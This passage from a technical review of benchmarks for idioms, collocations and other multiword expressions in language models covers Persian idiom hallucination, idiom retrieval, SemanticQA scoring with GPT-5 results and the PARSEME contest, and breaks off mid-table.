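Two native Persian speakers sorted the answers to the generation and translation tasks into three groups, and a third settled disagreements. An answer was correct if it was a real expression with the right meaning, incorrect if it was a real expression with the wrong meaning, and hallucinated if no such expression exists. Word-for-word translations counted as hallucinated because the prompt had ruled them out. Accepting any real expression with the right meaning avoids the main weakness of cloze tests that accept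 only one word.

One of the meanings was to regret a wrong action and firmly decide not to repeat it. The expected idiom was *posht-e dast-e khod rā dāgh kardan* ("to burn the back of one's hand"). A model wrongly answered with a real expression, "to break a vow", which implies repeating the mistake. For someone who feels superior to others, the expected idiom was *tāfte-ye jodā bāfte* ("a special thread spun separately"), but a model wrote "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't a Persian idiom.

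### Inventing an expression when asked for a real one

The table gives the percentage of answers in each group. The generation scores are for meanings from an online dictionary.

| Model | Generation: correct | Real but wrong | Invented | Translation: correct | Real but wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 9.0 | 31.0 |
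| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0 | 23.5 | 69.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 94.0 |

Newer models have since replaced all six. Each task has 200 items, so the margin of error is up to about 7 points either way. GPT-4.1's lead over Claude in translation could therefore be chance, but most of the other differences are too large for that.

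Hosseini and colleagues repeated the generation task with meanings paraphrased by GPT-4o to test whether the models were recalling the dictionary's exact wording. The share of correct answers changed by 3 points or less for five of the six models and rose by 8 points for Gemma, so such recall explains little of the scores.

GPT-4.1 invented fewer expressions than most of the models, mainly because it gave more correct answers. When GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma failed to give a correct answer in the generation task, each invented an expression 51% or 52% of the time. Qwen did so 75% of the time. Claude did so 30% of the time and more often gave a real expression with the wrong meaning.

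Invented phrases made up a larger share of the errors in translation, ranging from 71% for GPT-4.1 to 98% for Qwen. The English wording gives a model something to copy. Some of the bilingual French models, when they answered wrongly, also tended to choose literal translations of English idioms.

These figures may overstate how readily models invent expressions. The generation prompt told the model to output only the expression, which left no room for an answer such as "I don't know." Some inventions are also close to real phrases. In a line from Saadi's *Golestan*, a classic of Persian literature, a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love, and one model replaced "strictness" with "beating." That model had evidently learned most of the proverb, so its answer is weak evidence of a vocabulary gap.

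### Accepting an invented expression as genuine

Accepting an invented expression is a separate error. In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above its search results, would explain phrases that users had made up. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, it explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't deceive someone a second time. Zwicky (2025), in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes a WIRED report in which it explained "a loose dog won't surf" as a playful way of saying that something is unlikely. In these searches, as in two of Cruz's prompts, the user asked for the meaning and so implied that the phrase existed.

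Hosseini's team asked directly whether each phrase existed. Its 200 invented expressions are of four kinds:

- **A changed word:** "The moon won't stay behind the clouds", a proverb about the truth coming out, became "The sun won't stay behind the clouds".
- **A reversed meaning:** "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" became "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".
- **An imitated structure:** GPT-4o wrote new sayings with the contrasts and parallel phrases typical of Persian proverbs, without borrowing words from existing ones.
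- **A false cultural reference:** GPT-4o wrote sayings around rituals, historical figures or occupations that often appear in Persian proverbs.

The researchers made the first two kinds by hand. Native speakers reviewed all the expressions and confirmed that none appears in dictionaries or ordinary use.

Each model judged every expression twice, answering "Is it fake?" one time and "Is it real?" the other. The table shows the percentage of invented expressions each model accepted. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates of acceptance and of agreement between the two answers.

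| Model | Accepted when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted when asked "Is it real?" | Accepted both times | Rejected both times | Answered "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 78.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 62.0 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 59.5 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 36.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
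| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 4.5 | 23.5 |

All the models did better when asked whether an expression was real than when asked whether it was fake, and nearly all their contradictions came from answering "no" to both questions. DeepSeek-V3 did this for 121 of the 200 expressions, while no model answered "yes" to both for more than 1.5% of them. A habit of answering "no" would explain why most models score almost perfectly on "Is it real?", where "no" is always right. The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two questions. If the team ran them that way, the habit was to answer "yes", but the contradictions are just as common.

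The models handled changed words and false cultural references better than reversed meanings and imitated structures. A reversed proverb may be hard to spot because it keeps every word of the original, so a model that recognises the proverb by its words will accept it.

A model can be prone to inventing expressions without being prone to accepting invented ones, and vice versa. Claude invented the fewest expressions in the generation task, yet it accepted 43.5% of the team's inventions under both questions. Qwen invented the most but rejected 62% under both. A model must retrieve a whole idiom to produce it, but it can reject an invented one because nothing about it is familiar or because the model tends to reject everything. The detection task can't distinguish between these two explanations.

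### Why a test needs both real and invented expressions

In a hypothetical example, four models judge 100 real and 100 invented expressions. Two of the models know the same 70 real expressions but treat unfamiliar ones differently.

| Model | Real expressions accepted | Invented expressions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
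| Knows 70, rejects the rest | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| Knows 70, guesses on the rest | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |

If the test contained only real expressions, a model that accepts everything would get a perfect score, and a model that guesses would beat a careful one. The detection task has the opposite flaw. All its items are invented, so a model that rejects everything would come first.

Testers who have both figures can correct for guessing as in a multiple-choice test, using the share of invented expressions accepted as the chance level. For the model that guesses, this gives (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 70%, which is the share of real expressions it knows. For the model that accepts everything, it gives 0/0, because that model's answers carry no information about what it knows.

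Vocabulary tests for people have long included invented words for this reason, as in the work of Brysbaert and colleagues. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) recommends the yes-or-no format for language models too, partly because it is easy to automate. Hosseini's team could complete the detection task by asking the models the same two questions about the 200 real expressions from the generation task.

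### How far to trust the judges

The scores for generation and translation depend on people deciding whether an expression exists. The two annotators gave the same label to between 83.5% and 94% of each model's generated answers, and to between 88% and 96% of its translations. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

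Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 and was lowest for Qwen, even though the annotators agreed most often on Qwen's answers. Nearly all of those answers were inventions, so two people labelling them would often agree even by chance.

The two annotators agreed well for this kind of judgement, but both could be wrong about the same rare or regional proverb and count it as invented. The study also has no scores from ordinary Persian speakers. Producing an idiom from a definition is hard for people too, so GPT-4.1's 60.5% may be closer to a typical adult's score than it looks.

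Automatic judges did much worse, even with web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as the human annotators for 65% to 79% of each model's answers, and GPT-4.1 for 58% to 76%. On Qwen's translations, GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators only 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. The annotators had labelled 94% of these translations as inventions, so at most 6 points of the 41% disagreement can concern real expressions. GPT-4.1 must therefore have accepted at least 35% of the translations as real Persian idioms when they were invented, which is the error the benchmark measures. A study that relies on a model to grade idioms could miss many invented ones.

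### Finding an idiom in a ranked list

A tester who gives the model a fixed list of idioms to rank doesn't have to judge whether an expression exists. The task then works like a reverse dictionary, in which the user enters a meaning and gets a word. Kim (2021) built an early reverse dictionary of idioms for learners of English in *Idiomify*, an undergraduate project. The program searched film subtitles and transcripts of spoken English for 2,746 common idioms, treated each idiom as a single word, and learned an embedding for it from the words around it. To answer a query, it averaged the embeddings of the query's words and listed the nearest idioms. For "wait, excitedly, anxiously, hopefully", it listed "with bated breath" first.

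In a test of 100 idioms, when the query was a dictionary definition, the right idiom had a median rank of 128 among about 2,700. That is far better than the rank of about 1,350 expected by chance, but a learner would seldom see the right idiom on the first page of results. Rare idioms were especially hard to find. "Spectator sport", which occurred only about 75 times in the text, wasn't among the first ten results for keywords from its own definition.

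*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) presents a much larger resource, with over 190,000 example sentences for more than 12,000 English idioms, and meanings in English, Arabic and French. In the main retrieval task, a system ranks 13,803 idioms for each of 10,868 test sentences. The scores are mean reciprocal rank and top-k accuracy, which is the percentage of sentences for which the right idiom is among the first k.

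| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings alone | 64.0 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 0.707 |
| Embeddings and word matching | 76.1 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 0.817 |
| The same, with reranking | 83.8 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 0.869 |
| The same, with a reranker trained on the task | 88.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 0.897 |

Searching with embeddings is fast because the program computes one for each idiom in advance, but it never compares the sentence and the idiom directly. A reranker is a slower model that reads the sentence together with each idiom on a shortlist and reorders the list. Reranking raised top-1 accuracy by up to 12.4 points but top-5 accuracy by only 2.7, so it mostly moved the right idiom from a lower place to first. The best system's top-3 and top-5 scores are identical, which suggests that in the remaining 9% of cases the right idiom wasn't on the shortlist, and a reranker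 can't add idioms to the list.

These scores measure understanding of meaning less well than they seem to, because a test sentence can contain the idiom itself. For example, the answer to the query "finally broke the ice" is "break the ice". Adding word matching to the embeddings raised top-1 accuracy by 12.1 points, as you would expect if many queries contained their answers. Idiomify's test used definitions as queries, so its lower scores don't show that it was a worse system.

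A stricter test would use sentences that express the meaning in other words. *IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) does this for 107 English idioms. Given a sentence with an idiom such as "break the ice", a system has to find 60 sentences with the same meaning, 40 of which don't contain the idiom. Another 40 sentences use the idiom's words literally and count as wrong. The researchers scored 24 embedding models by R-precision, the share of the first R results that are right, where R is the total number of right sentences. With ordinary embeddings and no instructions, the best model scored 37.5%. The highest score in any setting without further training was 59.1%, for a model that received instructions and a query embedding based on the idiom's own words.

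IdiomX also includes a task that matches an Arabic sentence to an English idiom. Two general-purpose embedding models ranked the right idiom first only 15.9% and 19.1% of the time. After training on the task, the better one ranked it first 57.8% of the time and in the top five 76.1% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable. For an Arabic sentence about speaking slowly so that everyone understands, the expected answer was "slow down", but the system chose "please speak more slowly", which fits at least as well, though neither phrase is much of an idiom.

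A more serious problem is that some of the 13,803 idioms may be expressions that no English speaker uses, and a system gets credit for retrieving them. Sharara and Abi Akl took most of the idioms from dictionaries and collections of informal English, but had GPT-4-class models generate more to extend the list. Automatic filters then removed poor examples and duplicates, and the researchers leave broader human checking to future work.

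### Expressions that a model knows but can't produce

A ranking task also supplies the idioms, so the model only has to match one to a meaning. The Persian generation task comes closer to testing the model's expression inventory, because the model has to produce the phrase itself. But a model may fail to produce a phrase that is in its inventory.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, studied this with single words. They gave six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and counted a failure only if a model missed the word in all 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words. They could still pick most of the missed words from four options, but the researchers found that a model can often do this by choosing whichever option fits the definition.

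Giving the models a word's first letter provided stronger evidence that they had stored words they failed to name. Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism". When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 new attempts, compared with none of 20 without the hint. Across the English words that models had failed to name, the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over trying again without it. In Chinese, the first character raised it by 30. The hint almost never worked for invented words, which suggests that the models had stored the real ones. Xia and colleagues caution that a model might instead be searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter.

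The same method could be applied to idioms by giving the model the first word of the phrase. If DeepSeek-V3 could produce "to burn the back of one's hand" when given the word for "back", its low score in the generation task would reflect poor retrieval more than missing vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 found no correct expression for 82.5% of the meanings, but Hosseini's team gave no such hints, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of these idioms it doesn't know.

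## English: collocations, compounds and verb phrases in one benchmark

Most of the tests so far have used idioms. The meaning of a collocation such as "strong tea" is clear, so a test of collocations has to look at a model's choice of words. Espinosa-Anke, Codina-Filbà and Wanner (2021), in *Evaluating language models for the retrieval and categorization of lexical collocations*, hid one word of a collocation and checked how highly BERT ranked the words that English speakers use there. The later benchmark SemanticQA tests collocations, idioms, noun compounds and verb phrases, with many more kinds of task.

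### Ranking the partners of a word

A collocation has a base, which speakers choose for its meaning, and a collocate, which depends on the base. Intense applause is "thunderous", while intense rain is "heavy" or "torrential". Igor Mel'čuk, whose estimate of how many phrases people know was the highest of those above, sorts such pairs by lexical functions. A lexical function stands for one meaning and gives, for any base, the collocates that express it:

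Magn(rain) = heavy, torrential, violent …

Oper₁(lecture) = give, deliver, hold

Magn means "intense" and Oper₁ means "perform". The subscript on Oper marks which participant is the subject of the sentence. For example, "people lend support to a plan" is Oper₁, and "the plan finds support" is Oper₂.

Espinosa-Anke's team started from a list of collocations that Mel'čuk had made available, covering 16 of these relations, and found about 92,600 sentences containing them in English news text. The researchers hid the collocate in each test sentence and had BERT rank its tokens for the gap. They accepted any collocate listed for that base and relation. One of their scores was mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the best-placed acceptable word. The other was mean average precision, which also takes account of the rest. For a gap with m acceptable words at ranks r₁ to r_m, in ascending order,

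average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/r_m) / m

If "heavy" is ranked first and "torrential" fourth, and no other answer is acceptable, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75.

The sentence around the gap made a large difference. For "Hurricane Katrina brought ___ rain to Louisiana", BERT gave "heavy" a probability of 79.5%. For "Policeman earns applause for staying on duty in ___ rain", it gave "the" 85.1%. The benchmark counts "the" as wrong, although "the rain" is good English and BERT can evidently predict "heavy rain", as it did in the first sentence. Another fixed phrase can also displace the expected word. When "hard" was missing from a sentence about driving a hard bargain, BERT ranked "hard" second, behind "plea" (as in "plea bargain").

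The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which BERT read the complete sentence, including the answer, before the sentence with the gap. They also trained several models to name the relation, given a sentence and its collocation. The table shows six of the 16 relations. The last column gives the F1 score of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT and the best model on average.

| Relation | Example | Reciprocal rank, answer hidden | Reciprocal rank, answer visible | Naming the relation (F1) |
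|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform (Oper₁) | lend support | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Undergo (Oper₂) | find support | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Intense (Magn) | heavy smoker | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Genuine (Ver) | legitimate demand | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Non-genuine (AntiVer) | illegitimate demand | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Increase (IncepPredPlus) | temperatures rise | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

BERT did best on verbs that mean "perform", probably because few verbs make sense before a noun like "support". Almost any adjective can come before "demand", so the low scores for adjectives reflect how many words fit the blank more than the model's knowledge of collocations.

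The column with the answer visible mainly tests copying, but it is also a useful check on the method. BERT scored only 0.12 on verbs of increase even though the right word was in its input. Missing vocabulary can't explain that. BERT's tokenizer may have split some of the answers, or the program that reduced predictions to their dictionary forms may have missed matches such as "rising" for "rise". Espinosa-Anke and colleagues don't explain this low score. They also say the visible answer helps little with intensifiers, although the published score more than doubles.

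BERT was worst at completing collocations meaning "increase", although this relation was among the easiest to name. A model can therefore recognise these collocations as a group without being able to produce them. Models had more trouble telling "perform" from "undergo", which have the same meaning but differ in who is the subject. All of these models date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer tests still use the relations and sentences. In the follow-up *Multilingual Extraction and Categorization of Lexical Collocations with Graph-aware Transformers*, Espinosa Anke, Shvets and colleagues trained a model to find collocations in running text and name their relations.

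### Four kinds of phrase and three kinds of task

*Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SemanticQA, a benchmark built from existing English datasets, including the one by Espinosa-Anke's team. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) presented a first version, called LexBench, in a paper with the same main title, which echoes that of the paper by Sag and colleagues. The benchmark covers idioms, collocations, noun compounds and verb phrases, and it has three kinds of task.

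In a classification task, the model picks one of several options and is scored on accuracy. For an idiom, it decides what the words mean in a given sentence. One option is always that the phrase is a proper name, which is the right answer for "silver lining" in "Silver Lining Tire Recycling". For a compound, the model judges compositionality, and "fair play" counts as partly compositional. For a collocation, it identifies the lexical function, which is "intense" for "violent storm".

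In an extraction task, the model reads a sentence containing one phrase of a given type and must copy out that phrase. Only this task includes verb phrases, which are divided into light-verb constructions, verb-particle constructions and verbal idioms. In an interpretation task, the model explains a phrase in its own words. For "turning point", the expected answer is "the time of significant change (mostly positive) in situation".

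The compounds are fixed phrases only in a loose sense. One item is "ruler line", explained as "line drawn with a ruler". Few speakers would call that a conventional expression, and someone who has never heard it could work out its meaning, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model knows it as a fixed phrase.

### Exact spans and similar wording

Liu's team scores extraction by exact-span accuracy, the share of sentences for which the model returns exactly the words the annotators marked. In one sentence, a man's life is "not worth a plug nickel", and the marked idiom includes "not". A model that answered "worth a plug nickel" would score zero, the same as a model that picked a different part of the sentence. The team decided against partial credit because it would hide some errors of this kind. As a result, a model can lose a point over one word at the edge of a phrase it otherwise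 identified correctly.

Interpretation answers have no single right wording, so the team scores each one by its similarity to a reference explanation. The main metric is METEOR, and the team also reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has L words,

precision = L / (words in the answer)

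recall = L / (words in the reference)

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

METEOR matches words in any order, and it also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. It gives recall much more weight than precision, then subtracts a penalty if the matched words are scattered. A group of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts is a "chunk". In METEOR's original version,

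F = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

Liu's team uses a later version with different weights but the same basic design.

The weakness of both scores is easy to see in short explanations. For example, SemanticQA's reference explanation for "rocket science" is "something complex and difficult". The table gives the scores of three invented answers under the formulas above.

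| Answer | Is it right? | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| something difficult | yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| something simple and easy | no, the opposite | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a hard problem | yes | 0 | 0.13 |

The answer that means the opposite scores almost as well on METEOR as a good answer, and twice as well as another good one.

BERTScore, which the Quebec researchers used to filter their wrong options, uses embeddings to pair each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, then combines the average similarities into an F1 score. It can therefore give credit for "hard" in place of "difficult", but its scores fall within a narrow range. In SemanticQA, every model's BERTScore for explaining idioms is between 85.1 and 88.7 out of 100. In the LexBench tests, the smallest and largest Llama 2 models scored 85.8 and 86.6, although the larger one was 12 points better at finding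 idioms in sentences. Liu and colleagues suggested that similarity scores might not be sensitive enough to show such differences.

### GPT-5's results

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with people. "No examples" means the prompt contains only instructions (zero-shot), and "five examples" means it also contains five solved items (five-shot). All figures are out of 100.

| Task | Score | No examples | Five examples | People |
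|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms: choose the meaning in context | accuracy | 82.8 | 85.4 | 71.0 |
| Idioms: extract | exact span | 67.6 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Idioms: explain | METEOR | 13.9 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Collocations: name the relation | accuracy | 75.4 | 84.3 | 47.0 |
| Collocations: extract | exact span | 36.7 | 68.9 | 50.0 |
| Collocations: explain | METEOR | 33.7 | 37.4 | 16.7 |
| Compounds: judge compositionality | accuracy | 66.8 | 67.2 | 71.0 |
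| Compounds: extract | exact span | 64.3 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| Compounds: explain | METEOR | 57.3 | 75.3 | 17.2 |
| Verb-particle constructions: extract | exact span | 74.2 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| Light-verb constructions: extract | exact span | 28.9 | 38.3 | 55.0 |
| Verbal idioms: extract | exact span | 56.2 | 50.5 | 78.0 |

The phrases come from different datasets with different annotators, and Liu's team warns against comparing scores across phrase types, so these percentages don't show that GPT-5 explains compounds better than idioms.

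GPT-5 and the other models in the main comparison date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. SemanticQA's *Empirical findings*, a page on the project's website, adds a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 78.2% on the idiom multiple-choice task. The page cites the paper as the source of its numbers, but some of them differ. It lists GPT-5 at 73.4 for extracting collocations without examples, compared with 36.7 in the paper, and OpenAI's o3 at 81.5% on idiom detection, compared with 57.1% in the paper. The Gemini figures are therefore not reliable enough to show whether newer models do better.

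### Unclear instructions or missing knowledge

Given five solved examples, GPT-5 nearly doubled its score for extracting collocations, from 36.7% to 68.9%. The examples can show what the annotators meant by a collocation and how much of the sentence to copy. Five examples are too few to teach the 305 collocations in the test, and the model doesn't have to remember those anyway, since each one is in the sentence it is reading. So without examples, GPT-5 lost at least 32 points because it didn't know what answer the test required.

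Results from older models support this reading. Without examples, GPT-4 extracted 70.1% of the collocations in the same 320 LexBench items where GPT-3.5 extracted 53.4% and Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, extracted 34.7%. It is unlikely that GPT-3.5 knew more English collocations than Claude 3 Opus, or that GPT-5 knew half as many as GPT-4.

Some of the instructions may be wrong. For collocations, the prompt also names the relation to look for. In an example printed in both papers, the sentence is about getting up when the alarm clock rings, and the expected answer is "alarm clock rings". The stated relation is "strong or intense degree", although "sound" would fit. A model that followed the instruction and looked for an intensifier would find none. Neither paper shows how many of the 305 items have a mismatched label, or whether the error is only in the printed example.

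GPT-5's score on light-verb constructions improved much less with examples, from 28.9% to 38.3%. The percentages fit a set of 180 sentences, which would mean it got 69 right instead of 52, a gain about the size of the margin of error. People scored 55.0%. The unclear limits of the category are a more likely cause of the model's errors than a gap in its knowledge of English, since "make a decision" and "take a walk" are very common phrases. In "made a difficult decision", a model has to guess whether the annotators marked the adjective or only the verb and the noun. It also has to know which verbs count as light. Karakaş and Şimşek had to settle a similar question in their Turkish instructions, which tell the model to include idiomatic combinations of noun and verb.

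To test clearer instructions, Liu's team added a definition of the phrase type to the prompt. Without examples, the definition raised accuracy over all three kinds of verb phrase from 51.6% to 64.1% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and from 52.0% to 59.6% for GPT-5. With five examples, it added 6.9 points for GPT-5 but only 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the examples had already supplied most of the same information. The five-example baselines in this experiment are about 10 points higher than the main results imply, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the comparison without examples is safer to rely on.

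BERT Base, which the team trained on labelled sentences, extracted 52.2% of the light-verb constructions, compared with 43.3% for the best prompted model, Kimi K2. BERT is tiny next to Kimi K2 or GPT-5 and surely knows fewer English phrases, so its advantage came from training on the annotators' choices. The margin of error is wide here too, since BERT Large scored only 41.7%.

*Light or Full Verb?* (2026) offers another way to test light verbs, using a dataset of minimal pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical apart from the feature under test, so where a phrase begins and ends should matter less.

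### Naming the relation

The team also used the collocation data to vary the difficulty of one task, in which the model had to choose a collocation's lexical function from 2, 4, 8 or 16 relations. Each relation had 30 sentences. For the smaller sets, the researchers averaged the results from three random combinations of relations. The table shows accuracy in percent without examples, next to that of BERT Large trained on labelled collocations. The third column corrects DeepSeek-R1's score for guessing, using the formula for multiple-choice tests given earlier.

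| Relations | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, corrected | GPT-5 | BERT Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.7 | 63.4 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 58.5 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| 8 | 49.3 | 42.1 | 67.7 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 35.4 | 31.1 | 56.3 | 71.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls from 81.7% with two relations to 35.4% with 16. Part of the fall is due to chance, because a guess is right half the time with two relations and 6% of the time with 16. Corrected for chance, the score falls by about half, from 63.4 to 31.1. The two-relation result also depended heavily on which two relations the team drew, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points over the three draws.

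The full list of 16 relations also includes some that are closer in meaning, such as "perform" and "undergo", which the models of 2019 already confused. GPT-5 also confused similar relations on the main version, which has eight relations and 305 collocations. With five examples, it made 48 mistakes. It correctly identified 32 of the 33 "sound" collocations and 36 of the 37 "perform" ones, but it labelled 9 of the 40 "non-genuine" collocations "negative" and 6 of the 39 "genuine" ones "intense". Some of these errors are nearly matters of opinion, since a groundless accusation, for example, is both non-genuine and bad.

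Naming a relation is a different skill from knowing the phrase. A person can say "heavy rain" all their life without being able to sort it under Magn, and BERT's scores on verbs of increase show that a model can also have one ability without the other. Models' explicit knowledge of language structure is weak more generally. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) posed questions about the features of 2,660 languages, and even the best model was only moderately accurate. Models also have difficulty with lexical functions in French. *Q&A-LF*, by Petrov, Mancas and colleagues, tested four smaller models on French questions based on these functions, and the best reached about 70%.

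### Extraction errors in chained tasks

Someone who uses a model to explain a text wants it to find the difficult phrases as well as explain them. Liu's team therefore had models first extract a phrase and then explain or classify it.

For collocations without examples, GPT-5 extracted 26.2% of the phrases exactly. Its explanations of those phrases averaged 37.6 on METEOR, and its overall score was 9.9. For idioms, it extracted 48.3%, its explanations averaged 17.4, and the overall score was 8.4. The overall scores equal the product of the two steps:

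overall score = extraction accuracy × score on the correctly extracted phrases

For collocations, 0.262 × 37.6 = 9.9. The explanation of a wrongly extracted phrase earns nothing. A model that extracted "plug nickel" and correctly explained that the man's life was worthless would get zero. Much of the drop in the chained tasks therefore comes from the scoring rule and doesn't show that the errors disturbed the model's later work.

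The results of the classification chain support this. When GPT-5 had extracted a collocation correctly, it chose the right relation out of 16 in 63.4% of cases, compared with 56.3% when it did no extraction. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 34.7% and 35.4%. Extracting the phrase first therefore didn't hurt classification, at least on the phrases that the models had found. But the overall scores fell to 33.1% for GPT-5 and 16.0% for DeepSeek-R1, because both models missed about half of the phrases.

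Chaining may have made extraction harder. GPT-5 extracted 67.6% of the idioms when that was its only task and 48.3% when it also had to explain them, although the two experiments may have used different samples. Without examples, its extraction accuracy for collocations was 36.7% when that was its only task, 26.2% when it then had to explain them, and about 50% (calculated from the published scores) when it then had to classify them. This variation suggests that extraction accuracy depends on more than the model's knowledge of collocations.

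### What the human scores are worth

The human figures come from three graduate students of linguistics. According to the 2026 paper, each labelled 100 randomly chosen items per task after a short training phase. With 100 items, the margin of error is about 10 points either way for a score near 50%. The paper doesn't report how closely the students agreed or whether English is their first language, and both would matter for a test of English vocabulary. The human scores are identical in the 2024 and 2026 papers, although the team changed some of the test sets in between, so the students and the newer models did not all work on the same items.

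Several results are poor measures of skill. When asked to name the relation in a collocation, the students scored 47.0% and GPT-5, given examples, scored 84.3%. The students did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight relations. They lacked practice with the labels, but they presumably understood almost all of the phrases. They also extracted only 50.0% of the collocations exactly as the annotators had marked them. Annotators in the 2007 substitution contest had similar trouble agreeing on the exact form of a fixed phrase.

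When asked to explain the phrases, the students had METEOR scores of 20.5 for idioms and 17.2 for compounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, given five examples, scored 26.7 and 83.8. Linguistics students can surely explain a compound like "ruler line", but they wrote their explanations in their own words. The five examples showed Claude how the references are worded, and "line drawn with a ruler" follows a pattern that is easy to copy. The compounds and many of their paraphrases also come from a 2013 research contest, so models may have seen them in training. On idioms, all six models in the main comparison scored below the students when given no examples, and only four scored above them when given examples.

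The LexBench paper concluded from these human scores that models had matched people and surpassed them on most tasks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used the same scores only as a rough guide to how hard each task is. Their reading is better, because the people used their own words and categories, while the models had just seen what the reference answers look like.

The students beat every model on five of the twelve scores. Four of these are for extracting idioms and the three kinds of verb phrase. The fifth is for the compositionality of compounds, where the students led by less than one point. Verbal idioms are the best candidate for a real weakness in the models. The students found 78.0% of them and GPT-5 found 56.2%, a gap larger than the margin of error, and giving GPT-5 five examples lowered its score to 50.5%. Trained BERT Base, which had beaten GPT-5 on light verbs, found only 36.1%.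 Practice with the labels helps little here because a model has to recognise each verbal idiom separately.

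## Many languages: finding expressions in running text and matching them to pictures

In SemanticQA, the model is told what kind of phrase to look for, and every sentence contains one. Readers of ordinary text don't have that help. PARSEME, a network of researchers who mark multiword expressions in text by hand, runs a contest in which a system has to find every expression itself. *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task on Multilingual Identification and Paraphrasing* (Scholivet, Savary and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which covers 17 languages.

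A program can learn to mark phrases whose meaning it couldn't explain, because finding a phrase, like naming the relation in a collocation, is a different ability from knowing it. A low score in this contest is therefore weak evidence of a vocabulary gap.

### Marking expressions in 17 languages

The languages range from French, Polish and Japanese to Ancient Greek and the Egyptian of about 2700 to 2000 BC. This contest covers all types of expression, while earlier ones covered only those built around a verb. In the French sentence *En plus, ça fait partie du centre ville* ("Moreover, it is part of the city centre"), a system has to mark *en plus*, *fait partie* and *centre ville* as three separate groups. Other words can come between the parts, as in *fait toujours partie* ("is still part"). The same words can also be used literally. A Japanese phrase for "before breakfast" means "very easy"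 when it describes a problem, but people can also meet before breakfast.

The main score is an exact-match F1, like the exact-span scoring in SemanticQA but with a penalty for marking too much. A second F1 gives credit for each word. If a system marks only *fait* in *fait toujours partie*, it scores 0 on the first measure. On the second, its precision is 1, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.67.

The organisers had annotators mark new text for the test, because AI companies may have collected the older annotations. OpenAI's web crawler sent almost 3 million requests to two of their servers between April and December 2025.

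The table shows the five systems that entered all 17 languages. The two taggers are BERT-type models that the teams trained on annotated sentences to label each word as part of an expression or not. All figures are percentages, averaged over the languages.

| System | Method | Exact-match F1 | Word-level F1 | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | Precision, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTLB-STRUCT | trained tagger | 57.29 | 61.65 | 71.74 | 21.38 | 26.72 |
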